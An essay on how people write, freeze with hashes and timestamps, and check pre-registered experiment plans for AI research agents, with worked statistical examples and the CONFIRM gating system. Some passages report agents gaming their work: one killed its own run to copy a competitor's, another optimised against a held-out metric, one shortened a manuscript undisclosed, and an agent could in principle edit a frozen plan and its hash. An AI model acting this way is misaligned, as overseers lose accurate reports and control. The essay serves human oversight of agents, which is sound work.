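# Pre-specified experiment plans for AI research agents: writing them, carrying them out and checking the work against them

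## Why give an AI agent a written plan

A pre-specified experiment plan states what an experiment will test, how, and what result would count as support. It is fixed before any result exists. Medical researchers and psychologists write such plans for their own studies. A plan can also divide the work between a person and an AI agent, a system that writes code, runs programs and works through many steps without someone directing each one. The person decides what to test and what would count as an answer, the agent (or executor) carries out the experiment, and the person then compares the agent's work with the plan.

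Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a chatbot less sycophantic, or less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. The plan might call for five models trained with the new method and five without it, 500 test questions, a count of how often each model gives in to the user, and a rule that only a drop of ten percentage points or more counts as support. The agent writes the code, trains the ten models and reports the result. The researcher can check that report without trusting the agent's scientific judgment, by confirming that there were ten models and 500 questions, that the average includes every model, and that the drop is at least ten points.

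Some evidence suggests that this division of work between human and agent is roughly right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering of a research project without help but made little headway on the research question. The people who originally wrote the two questions rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are not many, but the paper's list of failures is useful. It includes poor judgment about what is good enough to publish and uncreative responses to flaws in the design, both of which a human can cover by writing the plan. It also includes instruction drift, which a plan does not prevent, because an agent that drifts from its instructions will drift from a plan too.

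### Pre-registration and the problem behind it

Written plans for AI agents are modelled on pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped plan before they collect or look at the data, so that others can compare it with the final report. According to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), the plan contains the hypotheses, the study design and the analysis.

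Psychologists took up preregistration in response to experiments that Daryl Bem published in 2011, which seemed to support precognition, the ability to see into the future. *Study preregistration* recounts that critics often blamed the findings on questionable research practices, such as running many analyses and selecting among the data. But Bem's methods looked much like those of mainstream psychology, which suggested that the field's usual methods could also produce evidence for many other false claims.

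Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in design and analysis that a plan leaves open and that can change the result, such as when to stop collecting data and which participants to exclude. P-hacking means adjusting these choices in response to the data until the result is statistically significant. Selective reporting means measuring several outcomes, or running several analyses, and writing up only the ones that came out well. HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means finding a pattern and then presenting it as the original hypothesis. Researchers can do any of these in good faith. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that people can HARK without meaning to, through hindsight or confirmation bias.

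A little arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose the new training method does nothing at all, and the executor tests its effect on 20 different behaviours instead of one. At the usual 5% level, a test of an effect that does not exist comes out "significant" one time in twenty, so it correctly stays negative with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, all 20 stay negative with probability

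0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

and the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* sets up the same sum for 20 genes. A report that mentions the one lucky behaviour and omits the other nineteen looks exactly like an honest 5% result. Statisticians have a simple correction: divide the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 4.9%. But a reader can only apply it if she knows that there were 20 tests. (Twenty analyses of the same data usually overlap, so in practice the figure will tend to be below 64%. It will still be well above 5%.)

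Twenty analyses that would take a human a few days may be a loop in a script for an agent. *The AutoResearch Moment* (2026), a position paper on automated research, starts from the point that agents can generate and run experimental branches with little effort. A successful run then proves little by itself, and people should be held accountable for the claims they make. If a plan names one behaviour and one test in advance, the other nineteen analyses can still be studied, but they can no longer be presented as the result.

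That is the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research. In confirmatory research, the researcher tests a hypothesis stated before seeing the data. In exploratory research, she chooses hypotheses, measures or next steps based on the results so far. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* treats both as important to science and objects only to mixing them up, because standard significance tests lose their validity when a hypothesis is tested on the same results that suggested it. *Preregistration of exploratory research* calls this mixing a logical fallacy that is common in biomedicine. If the executor in the example notices that the method reduced sycophancy only on medical questions, it may well have found a real effect, but the researcher needs new medical questions, and probably new models, to find out.

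### Whether it changed results in human science

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large trials in heart medicine, all of drugs or dietary supplements, that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main one a trial is designed to test. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. By the later period, the United States had set up ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which investigators must declare their outcomes in advance. Investigators registered all 25 later trials there before publication, but none of the earlier 30.

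Kaplan and Irvin say explicitly that they cannot credit the registry with the whole fall, because their data include no early registered trials or late unregistered ones to compare. They did rule out some other explanations. For instance, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). But two other changes could also have contributed to the fall. Ordinary cardiac care kept improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the Institute took a direct part in more of the later trials.

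Another of their counts is more persuasive. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Whatever caused the fall in the success rate, investigators who were free to pick their outcome afterwards could have claimed success in almost half of these trials, which is not far from the old rate of 57%.

Psychology offers a similar contrast. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They suggest that the gap may partly arise because registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or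 both. The comparison cannot separate these two effects, because a registered report both fixes the plan and removes the journal's preference for positive results.

The evidence that a plan helps without reviewers is less encouraging. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports and matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The proportion of positive results was 0.69 in the pre-registered studies and 0.68 in the others. The pre-registered studies did look better prepared. Of these, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis (a calculation of how much data a study needs to detect the effect it is looking for), against 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 against 116. The null result is not conclusive, because the comparison counted many minor results alongside the main ones, which may have hidden a difference,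 and because people who choose to pre-register probably differ from people who do not.

Still, the large drop appears where someone else reviews the plan and commits to it, with little or no change where authors deposit their own plans. Audits of human studies have also found many undisclosed departures from registered plans. Depositing a plan is the easy part, and it will probably do little to control an AI agent unless someone checks the agent's work against it.

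### Why alignment researchers want a check on the process

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. People who hope to hand much of this work to AI agents have a special reason to be interested in plans. Research on making systems more capable, by contrast, can often rely on a benchmark, a standard test with a score. The agent trains a model, runs the test and keeps the change if the score goes up. If the test is sound, it matters less how the agent arrived at the change.

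Alignment mostly lacks such a score. Researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions that nobody intended, but they cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Instead, they use proxies, such as honesty tests or trials of a technique on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal about a deployed model's behavior. Some alignment failures do have public benchmarks, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents working on such failures. But the company adds that evaluations like the ones it used are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

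In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by a number that should go up. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether the experiment was a good one and whether the hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual research can be evaluated only by thinking and arguing about it. He puts a lot of alignment research under normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, because humanity has a good record in fields like physics and biology. A written plan is also most useful in normal science, because a trustworthy number makes a plan less necessary and a purely conceptual argument has no experimental result to predict.

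Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader can judge a physics textbook by reading it or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. The less reliable the evaluation of the output is, the more evaluators have to rely on the process. Checking an experiment against its plan is one way to evaluate the process, though Carlsmith has other methods in mind, chiefly studying how an AI behaves across many tasks and examining its internals.

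Even where a score exists, it can hide what the agents did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on three automated research runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact, describes a run that the human researcher at first reported as a success. The score had climbed steadily and showed no sign of trouble, but a closer look at individual agents showed that one had killed its own run to copy a competitor's. Another had called the public metric "uninformative" and begun optimising directly against the held-out one, the score on data that was supposed to stay out of reach until the end.

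The best evidence against giving an agent a written plan comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They had nine Claude agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and scored each method by the fraction it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly supervised strong one. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, with no prescribed procedure. In preliminary experiments, workflows prescribed by humans had often made the agents perform worse.

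So a detailed plan has a drawback, possibly a serious one. But the task was unusual. Wen and colleagues chose it because its outcome could be graded, which they say is not true of most alignment research today. Giving agents freedom does little harm when a held-out test can separate good ideas from bad. Even with that test, the agents found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was often the correct one.

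### Where the proposal comes from

Nobody seems to have worked out a complete scheme in which a human writes the plan, an AI carries it out and the work is checked against the plan, but parts of it appear in different sources. Carlsmith gives a reason to examine the process. Bowkis and colleagues come closer to the full scheme. They sketch an early stage of automation in which humans set the targets and research directions and weigh the evidence at the end, while agents do fairly open-ended work in between.

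That is looser than a plan, and their own example shows what the looseness leaves to the agent. In automated red teaming, where one AI probes another for bad behaviour, the agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what happened and how to present it. These are researcher degrees of freedom, and here the executor holds them. (The larger worry of Bowkis and colleagues, that automated research will contain errors nobody detects, does not disappear when a human writes the plan.)

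David Demitri Africa sorts alignment tasks by how soon AI could take them over. One of his categories, "specified technical execution", includes running an experiment with clearly defined parameters. Writing a plan can be seen as a way to move work into that category.

Other proposals extend pre-registration to research involving AI. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for studies in which the agents are the subjects, not the experimenters. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) covers research that uses a language model as an instrument, for example to label data. It proposes that researchers settle their procedure on current models, commit to it, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. It recommends the same commitment for autonomous research systems. *CONFIRM*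 (2026), a framework for brain-imaging analysis, locks the plan before the agent reads any outcome data and uses fixed code to compute every number, but the agent itself writes the plan from a question in ordinary language.

Some researchers already work this way. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under one person's direction, and nearly every study that called a model had a registered plan before the first call. No human rated or adjudicated anything in it, so the human contribution was small. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of automated decision-makers in a game and a simulated conveyor, comes closest to the full division of labour, although agents helped to design the experiments as well as writing and running the code. The human authors reviewed each design and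 result, froze every experiment as a pre-registration before it ran, and had a script check each reported number against the logged data. These checks caught two errors, one of them a draft in which an agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so.

These pieces suggest a sequence: write, freeze, execute, check, amend. A human writes the plan. Before the first result exists, someone freezes it by making it unalterable or making any later change visible. The agent executes the plan and leaves an execution record of code, configurations, logs and raw outputs. A conformance check then compares that record and the report with the plan, item by item, and lists every deviation, disclosed or not. Amending is listed last but usually happens during execution, when a measure turns out to be useless and someone has to change the frozen plan, recording the date, the reason and which results they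 had already seen.

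## What the plan has to contain

A plan has to specify every choice that could change the result, because the executor will make any choice it leaves open. An invented example shows how many such choices there are.

A researcher wants to know whether honesty training (extra training on examples of truthful answers) makes a small language model less deceptive. She has 1,000 fixed prompts, each of which gives the model a fact and a reason to hide it. In one, the model plays a sales assistant who knows that a used car has a faulty gearbox, and a customer asks whether anything is wrong with the car. An answer counts as deceptive if the model denies the fact. Her first draft of a plan reads:

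> Does honesty training lower the model's rate of deceptive answers on the 1,000 prompts? We will train two arms, one with honesty training and one without, with five seeds each. The claim counts as supported if the mean rate is at least 5 percentage points lower in the arm with honesty training. We will exclude only runs that crash.

(An arm is a group of runs that get the same treatment. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples.)

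An executor could follow this plan exactly in many different ways, even though it looks quite strict, and some of those ways would give opposite answers.

### Filling the gaps in a short plan

The draft does contain a hypothesis with a direction, that the rate should fall, so an executor that finds a rise cannot present it as what the researcher expected.

The meaning of "the rate" is less clear. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate the estimand, and here it is ambiguous if a model sometimes refuses to answer. Suppose the models without honesty training deceive on 300 of 1,000 prompts and never refuse, while the trained models deceive on 240 and refuse on 200. As a share of all prompts, deception falls from 30% to 24%, which supports the claim. As a share of answered prompts, it stays at 30% (240 of 800), which does not. Either choice is defensible. A model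 that refuses has not deceived anyone, which is a reason to count all prompts, but doing so also rewards training that only teaches the model to refuse. The researcher has to choose before she knows which choice favours her hypothesis.

The plan also needs to specify what the executor may use each dataset for. The executor has to debug its code and choose settings such as the learning rate, and if it does this on the 1,000 test prompts, it will fit the method to them. So it needs a separate set of development prompts. Someone should also check the honesty training data for near-copies of the test prompts.

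"One without" also leaves the baseline ambiguous. It could mean the original model or a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary conversations. If the baseline is the original model, a fall in deception might come from extra training of any kind. An executor can make almost any method look good by tuning it carefully and leaving the baseline at its default settings, so both arms should get the same tuning effort.

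Five seeds per arm may look like a detail, but the decision rule depends on it. Suppose that runs that differ only in their seed vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (a made-up figure). With n runs in each arm, the difference between the two means then has a standard error of

4 × √(2/n),

which is about 5.7 points for one run per arm and 2.5 points for five. If honesty training does nothing, the chance of seeing a fall of 5 points or more anyway is about 19% with one run per arm and about 2.4% with five, assuming a normal distribution. The rule is also strict in the other direction. If the true fall is exactly 5 points, the claim will fail half the time, and even a true fall of 8 points will miss the threshold in about one study in eight.

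With so few runs, excluding one can decide whether the claim succeeds. Suppose the baseline mean is 30% and the five honesty runs come out at 22%, 24%, 25%, 26% and 31%. Their mean is 25.6%, a fall of 4.4 points, and the claim fails. Without the last run, the mean is 24.25%, a fall of 5.75 points, and the claim succeeds. An executor looking at that last run may well find something odd about it. The draft allows it to drop a run that crashes. A process that dies halfway has clearly crashed, but a run that finishes and produces a model that writes gibberish arguably hasn't, so the plan needs a definition that covers that case.

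The plan should include a stopping rule that fixes the number of runs and the length of each one. Suppose the fall is 4.4 points after five seeds, which is short of the threshold. Without a stopping rule, the executor could train a sixth and a seventh seed and stop once the mean reaches the threshold.

The decision rule should cover every possible outcome. Under the draft, a fall of 4.4 points leaves the claim unsupported but does not show that the training has no effect. A fall of 4.96 points also fails, but it would pass if the executor rounded it first, so the plan should forbid rounding before the comparison.

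The remaining parts of the plan matter more for checking the work than for the result. The required files should include the code, the settings, the logs of every run (including crashed ones) and all 10,000 answers with their labels, because nobody can recompute the rates without the answers. A budget needs an instruction for what to do when it runs out. Otherwise, an executor whose budget covers only seven runs may train seven and write the report as though the plan had called for seven.

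Finally, the plan should list what the executor is free to decide, such as which software library to use or how to lay out the files. These choices hardly ever affect the result, so fixing them would only make the plan longer. The list also lets the checker treat any other unplanned choice as a deviation.

### Extra choices when the subject is a model

In this example, the small model is the subject of the experiment, as a person is in a psychology study. Vaccaro's template therefore applies to the small model, not to the agent that trains and tests it.

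Many of the choices she lists have no counterpart in research on people. One is the exact version of the model, which matters because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Others are the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), the random seed, the maximum length of an answer and the number of retries. She wants the prompts in the plan word for word, because small changes in wording or formatting can change what a model does.

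Then someone has to turn the answers into data, a step called parsing. If the sales assistant replies "Not as far as I know", a rule has to determine whether that counts as a denial. Researchers often use a second model as a judge. In that case, Vaccaro's template also requires the judge's version and instructions, and a procedure for cases where judges disagree or refuse.

These choices multiply, so a dozen wordings of the prompt, three models, four temperatures and three ways of treating refusals already make 432 versions of one experiment. Vaccaro points out that an extra version takes seconds to run and costs pennies. She examined anchoring in language models across 2,430 versions of an experiment, which differed in choices such as the model family, the system prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers. Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number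 one has just seen. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick out versions in which models from three different families all show human-like anchoring, and the result would look like a robustness check.

Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose what they tried before they wrote the plan. It isn't wrong to test fifteen prompts and register one, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected result. In the honesty example, the researcher might have started with 3,000 prompts and kept the 1,000 on which an earlier honesty-trained model did well. That would matter a great deal, and checking the executor's work against the plan would not reveal it.

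With the gaps filled, the invented plan might look like this:

| Part | Invented plan for the honesty study |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Honesty training lowers the rate of deceptive answers. |
| Quantity | Deceptive answers as a share of all 1,000 prompts, averaged over the runs in each arm. The effect is the baseline mean minus the honesty mean. Report refusals separately. |
| Data | One named training set per arm, 200 development prompts for debugging and tuning, and 1,000 test prompts for the final measurement only. |
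| Baseline | The same starting model, with the same number of training steps on ordinary conversations and the same tuning effort. |
| Runs | Five per arm, with seeds 1 to 5. |
| Exclusion and stopping | Exclude no run unless it crashes, meaning that the process ends before the last training step. Restart a crashed run once, with the same seed. Add no further seeds. |
| Model settings | A named version of the small model, word-for-word prompts, temperature 0, one answer per prompt and no retries. |
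| Labelling | A named version of a judge model, with word-for-word instructions, labels each answer as deceptive, not deceptive or a refusal. |
| Decision rule | Supported if the mean rate falls by at least 5 percentage points, before rounding. Otherwise not supported. |
| Required files | Code, settings, logs of every run, and all answers with their labels. |
| Budget | 200 hours on one graphics processor. If that runs out, stop and report the study as incomplete. |
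| Left to the executor | Software libraries, file layout, the order of the runs, and the learning rate, which it chooses for both arms by the same search on the development prompts. |

### How a benchmark specifies research tasks

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote something similar for 15 real research problems in *Into the Unknown*. Their benchmark gives an agent a scientific paper with its code and data, and the agent has to carry out a follow-up study and write it up. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed follow-ups to their own work. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups.

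For each problem, the agent receives a task specification with seven components, which correspond roughly to the parts above:

| Component of the task specification | Nearest part of a plan |
|---|---|
| Direction for the follow-up, with the background needed to pursue it | Hypothesis |
| Components held fixed | Data, baselines, experimental settings |
| Design space left open | What the executor may decide |
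| Success conditions | Quantity and decision rule |
| Required deliverables | Required files |
| Conduct, such as tracing every reported number to a log | Rules that make checking possible |
| Computing resources and operating constraints | Budget |

A direction is less specific than a hypothesis. About half of the 15 directions are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. For these, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

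A plan could limit this freedom as Lee and colleagues do, by letting the executor make the choice only before it has seen the answer. In a task on simulating plasma with a quantum chip, the agent chooses how to extend the existing model, but it has to record its choice in a file before the validation runs, along with the main quantity it will measure, the values it will test and the size of disagreement it will tolerate. Elsewhere, the agent may choose different settings for each of five test functions, but it has to use the same procedure to choose them all. The learning rate in the invented plan works the same way.

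The seven components include no separate entry for exclusions, which seems to have caused a problem in at least one task. The reference data for a study of forces between atoms contained a folder of unconverged calculations, whose energies and forces were unreliable. The draft specification did not mention the folder, and the rule to exclude it was added only when a scientist reviewed the text. An agent working from the draft could have included those data without breaking any rule.

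### How much a written method leaves open

*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether a competent executor would fill most of these gaps sensibly. The study used 48 papers in economics and political science whose published results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, leaving out all the results. Agents then received this description, the original data and the paper's tables with the numbers blanked out, and had to write the analysis from scratch without seeing the paper, its code or its results.

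Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and handle files. Depending on the combination, 78% to 91% of the regression coefficients that the agents produced had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%, so these results are good but less impressive than they seem. The agents also failed to produce some coefficients, and counting those as misses lowers the range to 51% to 75%. The best combination came within 2% of the published value for 43% of its coefficients, and the worst did so for 21%.

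Some of the gaps behind these failures were tiny. In one paper, the data used a number for each political party, but the text did not give the number for the Democrats. One agent wrongly assumed it was 100, and another correctly assumed it was 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic without specifying which of several kinds it was. One agent used its software's default, while another worked out which kind the authors had probably used.

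Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of the discrepancies to the papers, whose descriptions were incomplete or did not match the code, and the second largest to the agents. Missing data and mistakes in extracting the methods account for some of the rest. The ranking is rather shaky because a language model assigned the causes. In one set of examples, several agents replaced a paper's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, with something simpler. The model attributed some of these cases to the agent and others to the paper.

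Kohler and colleagues ran their full procedure twice more on 20 of the papers with two of the agents. About half of the coefficients differed between two runs of the same agent by more than the paper's own margin of error. The overall grades for the tables were much steadier, and more than 80% of them moved by at most one step on a five-step scale.

These were published methods sections that weren't written as instructions for an agent, so a plan written for an agent should do better. However, the agents only had to analyse existing data. In the honesty study, the executor also has to train models, generate answers and label them, which leaves more room for choices that the plan doesn't specify.

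Researchers who do write plans are often vague too. Bakker and colleagues in 2020, and later van den Akker and colleagues, found ambiguities in how psychologists' pre-registrations describe the design, hypotheses and analysis. This is partly because many psychology templates have broad headings with room for a block of text, where researchers may list several variables and analyses but calculate a sample size for only one. The World Health Organization's standard for registering clinical trials has 24 separate items, most of which take a short answer. It does not require a detailed analysis plan, but a reader can find the primary outcome and compare it with the one in the published report.

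A psychologist who writes a vague plan usually carries it out herself and knows roughly what she meant. Vagueness is a problem in human research because it leaves her room to change her mind. An AI agent carrying out someone else's vague plan has to guess what the writer meant, and it may guess differently each time.

### Why not write the code instead

If every gap in a plan is a risk, a programmer might object that a plan without gaps is just a program, so the researcher could skip the prose and write the code herself. Kohler and colleagues lean toward this view at the end of their paper, where they describe code as "a complete, machine-readable specification of the analysis pipeline".

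The objection is right about parts of a plan. The decision rule in the honesty study needs perhaps twenty lines of code to take the table of labels and return "supported" or "not supported". The researcher can write this code in advance and test it on made-up labels, which will remove any ambiguity about refusals or rounding.

Code works less well as the plan for a whole study. The original code for the 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues examined averaged 5,324 lines per paper. A researcher who writes that much has done most of the work she wanted to delegate. If the agent writes the code and it then serves as the plan, she has nothing separate to check it against. Suppose the agent's code accidentally leaves refusals out of the denominator. Only someone who has the written instruction "as a share of all 1,000 prompts" can see that the code is wrong. Kohler and colleagues end up with a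 similar division of labour, in which the code is the authority on what the researchers did, the text explains why they did it, and someone checks that the two agree.

So a plan can be much shorter than the code, as long as it settles the choices that matter. It is hard to know which ones those are, and few people would have guessed that a party code would be among them. One way to find out would be to give the same draft plan and made-up data to two agents separately and see where their programs disagree. This would miss any choice that both agents made the same way. Kohler and colleagues found that agents agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, especially when they came from the same company, so the two agents should probably come from different companies.

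### Who writes the plan

A plan as detailed as the one for the honesty study is tedious to write, but language models are good at this kind of writing. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 do most of it. Each scientist proposed a direction in two or three sentences and described what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. The model expanded these answers into a full task specification and the rubrics for grading the result. The scientists then edited the drafts line by line, making 112 changes across the 15 problems.

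Many of the edits clarified wording that had seemed precise. One draft required a new method to be faster on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The edit defined the strongest result as matching the accuracy of both baselines with no more than half of the measurements on at least four of the five functions. Another draft allowed a variance of at most twice the baseline's. The scientist added that the agent must state in advance how it would classify a borderline value such as 2.04 ± 0.1. A third draft required the agent to report all seeds. The scientist had to explain that this meant random number seeds, because in laser physics a seed can also be a laser beam.

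Other edits corrected the science. One draft assumed that a software package already contained the two methods meant as baselines, when it only contained tools for building them. In the plasma task, the draft told the agent to commit in advance to one physical phenomenon and then model it. The scientist pointed out that nobody knew yet which phenomena each version of the model could describe, so the agent should commit to a version of the model and then find out. The draft was clear about what to commit to, but it took a physicist to notice that this was the wrong choice. More than a dozen of the 112 edits trace back to this mistake, which had spread through the specification and the rubric.

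Human editing can also make a plan less precise. In a task on modelling metals, the draft required the main comparison on one named group of test data. The scientist changed this to all groups that show "similar" convergence, without saying how similar. There may have been good scientific reasons for the change, but the new version is harder for a checker to apply.

The number of edits does not show how much of the final text reflects a scientist's decision. It comes to about seven per problem, many of them in pairs because the same change had to go into both the specification and the rubric, and a few only removed stray formatting marks. The edits also show only what the scientists noticed. Everything they passed over stayed as the model had written it, including thresholds and rules that they might never have thought about. (Claude Opus 5 was also one of the nine agents that later attempted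 the tasks. None of the nine produced a submission that met all the conditions, so it hardly wrote itself an easy exam, but an executor that drafts its own plan could in principle leave itself convenient gaps.)

This weakens the original proposal a little, because the plan was supposed to be where human judgment enters. A researcher could keep the most important part of that judgment by writing the quantity, the exclusion rule and the decision rule herself and leaving the rest to a model. In the honesty study, those three items take about a hundred words. She could also have the model mark every number and rule it supplied, so that she knows which ones no person has chosen yet.

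## Freezing the plan before any result exists

Freezing the plan guards against changes made to fit the results, including those made without any intent to cheat. Suppose the plan for the honesty study requires a fall of at least 5 points, and the study finds a fall of 4.4. Anyone who can still edit the plan can change the 5 to a 4. A researcher might do this because they remember hesitating between the two numbers, or an agent told to tidy the project folder might do it to make the plan match the results.

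### From a draft to a frozen plan

Before freezing the plan, the researcher should check that it is complete. A short program can do this by comparing the plan with a schema, which lists the required fields and the kind of value each must hold. The program would reject the honesty plan if the exclusion rule were blank or if the threshold were "substantial". But it would accept a threshold of 50 points, because it checks only the form.

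She then computes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing the 5 to a 4 produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how models change over long coding sessions, has 15 plan documents with published hashes. In the copies for anonymous review, six of these documents have a placeholder instead of the author's name, and those six do not match their published hashes.

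One hash can also cover several files. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study that compares decision models with the market, uses a single hash for the plan, every configuration file and the analysis code. Any later change to the analysis can then be detected, even if the plan stays the same.

A hash shows that a document has not changed since it was hashed, but not when it was hashed. Serval (2026) makes this point in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* about his own plans for testing how language models lose count during long tasks. His evidence for the order of events is his history in git, a program that records versions of files and dates them by the clock on the author's own computer. He made one of his formal hashes after reading the table of results, so he does not call that test pre-registered.

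Someone outside the project therefore has to record the hash. The small open-source tool *prereg*, from reproducible-science, automates this. When the researcher types "prereg freeze", the tool hashes the plan, saves the hash with the time and the current version of the project, and sends the hash to OpenTimestamps, a public timestamping service. OpenTimestamps adds it to the Bitcoin blockchain, usually within a few hours. The researcher must have written the plan by the date of that block. Only the hash leaves her computer, so the plan stays private.

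Several AI studies presented as pre-registered lack an independent timestamp. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on local file times and hashes, with no outside registry. Yang and Shi (2026) do the same in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*. They list the creation times of 16 plan documents, but only "as a record, not as proof". Both papers disclose this, and the missing timestamp matters little to readers who trust the authors. It matters more when the plan is meant to remove the need to trust the executor.

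A prediction's timestamp also has to be compared with a recorded time for the run that tested it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) makes this comparison for 88 registered predictions. The prediction came before the run in 83 cases and did not in two. The other three have no recorded run time. Training for those three began about a minute after the prediction was filed, but the two times come from different machines, so a small error in either clock could reverse the order.

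The frozen plan should be stored where the executor cannot write. The *prereg* tool marks the file as read-only and does not allow it to be frozen again, so any change has to go into a separate, dated amendment. But an agent that can run ordinary commands can remove the read-only mark. If it edits both the plan and the saved hash, the tool's basic check still passes, and only the project's history or a copy held elsewhere reveals the change. The researcher can prevent this by keeping the plan and the hash under an account the agent cannot access.

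Finally, she freezes the code that applies the decision rule, so nobody has to judge whether 4.4 is close enough to 5. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) fixed one rule in algebra before the first compressed model existed, and it reports whatever the rule returns.

Frozen code can still be wrong. Serval's original scoring program gave each answer a single label, so one error could hide another in the same answer. An external reviewer noticed this, and Serval rescored everything. One comparison that had looked highly significant (p = 0.0002) was no longer significant (p = 0.71). Testing the program on a few made-up answers with two errors each would probably have exposed the problem before the freeze.

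### CONFIRM

*CONFIRM*, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues, is a detailed example of a frozen plan for an AI agent. It starts with a question about brain scans, such as whether the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. A language model turns the question into a plan with six parts:

C = (θ, D_disc, D_rep, Z, M₀, G)

Here θ is the effect to estimate, including its expected direction. In the example, the expected effect is a smaller hippocampus in people with dementia than in people without it. D_disc is the dataset for the main test, and D_rep is a separate dataset for replication. Z lists the variables to adjust for, such as age, sex, head size and scanner. M₀ is the number of tests declared in the plan, which is one in this case, and G contains the thresholds for passing.

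A program checks the plan against a schema, hashes it and locks it before reading any outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis. The language model writes the summary, but another program discards any number in it that differs from the recorded results.

Whether the system may report the claim depends on five checks, or gates. For a claim about a single brain measure, the default rules are:

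| Gate | The claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The record shows how the agent selected the claim, the selection did not use the full dataset, and p ≤ 0.05/M_eff in the predicted direction. |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for every recorded difference in site, scanner, field strength or software that is associated with the predictor (at p < 0.05). |
| Power | The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a reference effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations. |
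| Analytic stability | At least 60% of 24 alternative analyses give a significant result in the predicted direction. |
| Replication | The effect has the predicted direction and p < 0.05 in every replication dataset. |

Claims about patterns across the whole brain have similar rules. The user chooses one of three standards before seeing any results. Screen requires only the multiplicity and confound gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full requires all five gates.

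M_eff is the number of tests the claim has to pay for:

M_eff = max(M₀, M_history, M_observed)

M_history is the number of tests in the agent's log, and M_observed is the number the code ran. Suppose the agent declares one test in its plan, logs tests of 12 brain regions before choosing the hippocampus, and tests four regions in its final code. M_eff is then 12, and the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. A result with p = 0.01 would have passed if only the declared test were counted, but it fails at the lower threshold.

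The formula uses the largest of the three counts, not their sum. If the four final tests were not among the earlier 12, the true total would be 16 and the threshold should be about 0.0031. The formula also misses any test the agent ran but did not log.

### How well the gates worked

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 489 claims with frozen plans. They built 150 of these as controls, each with a deliberate flaw that should stop anyone from reporting it. In 42 controls, the two groups came mostly from different scanning sites, so scanner differences could be mistaken for brain differences. Another 42 presented the best of many tests without correcting for multiple testing, and 42 used shuffled diagnoses. The rest had samples that were too small (21) or effects that did not replicate (3).

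They compared the three standards with four other ways of deciding what to report. The table's figures for real claims cover 46 claims about single brain measures, 31 of which the published literature supports.

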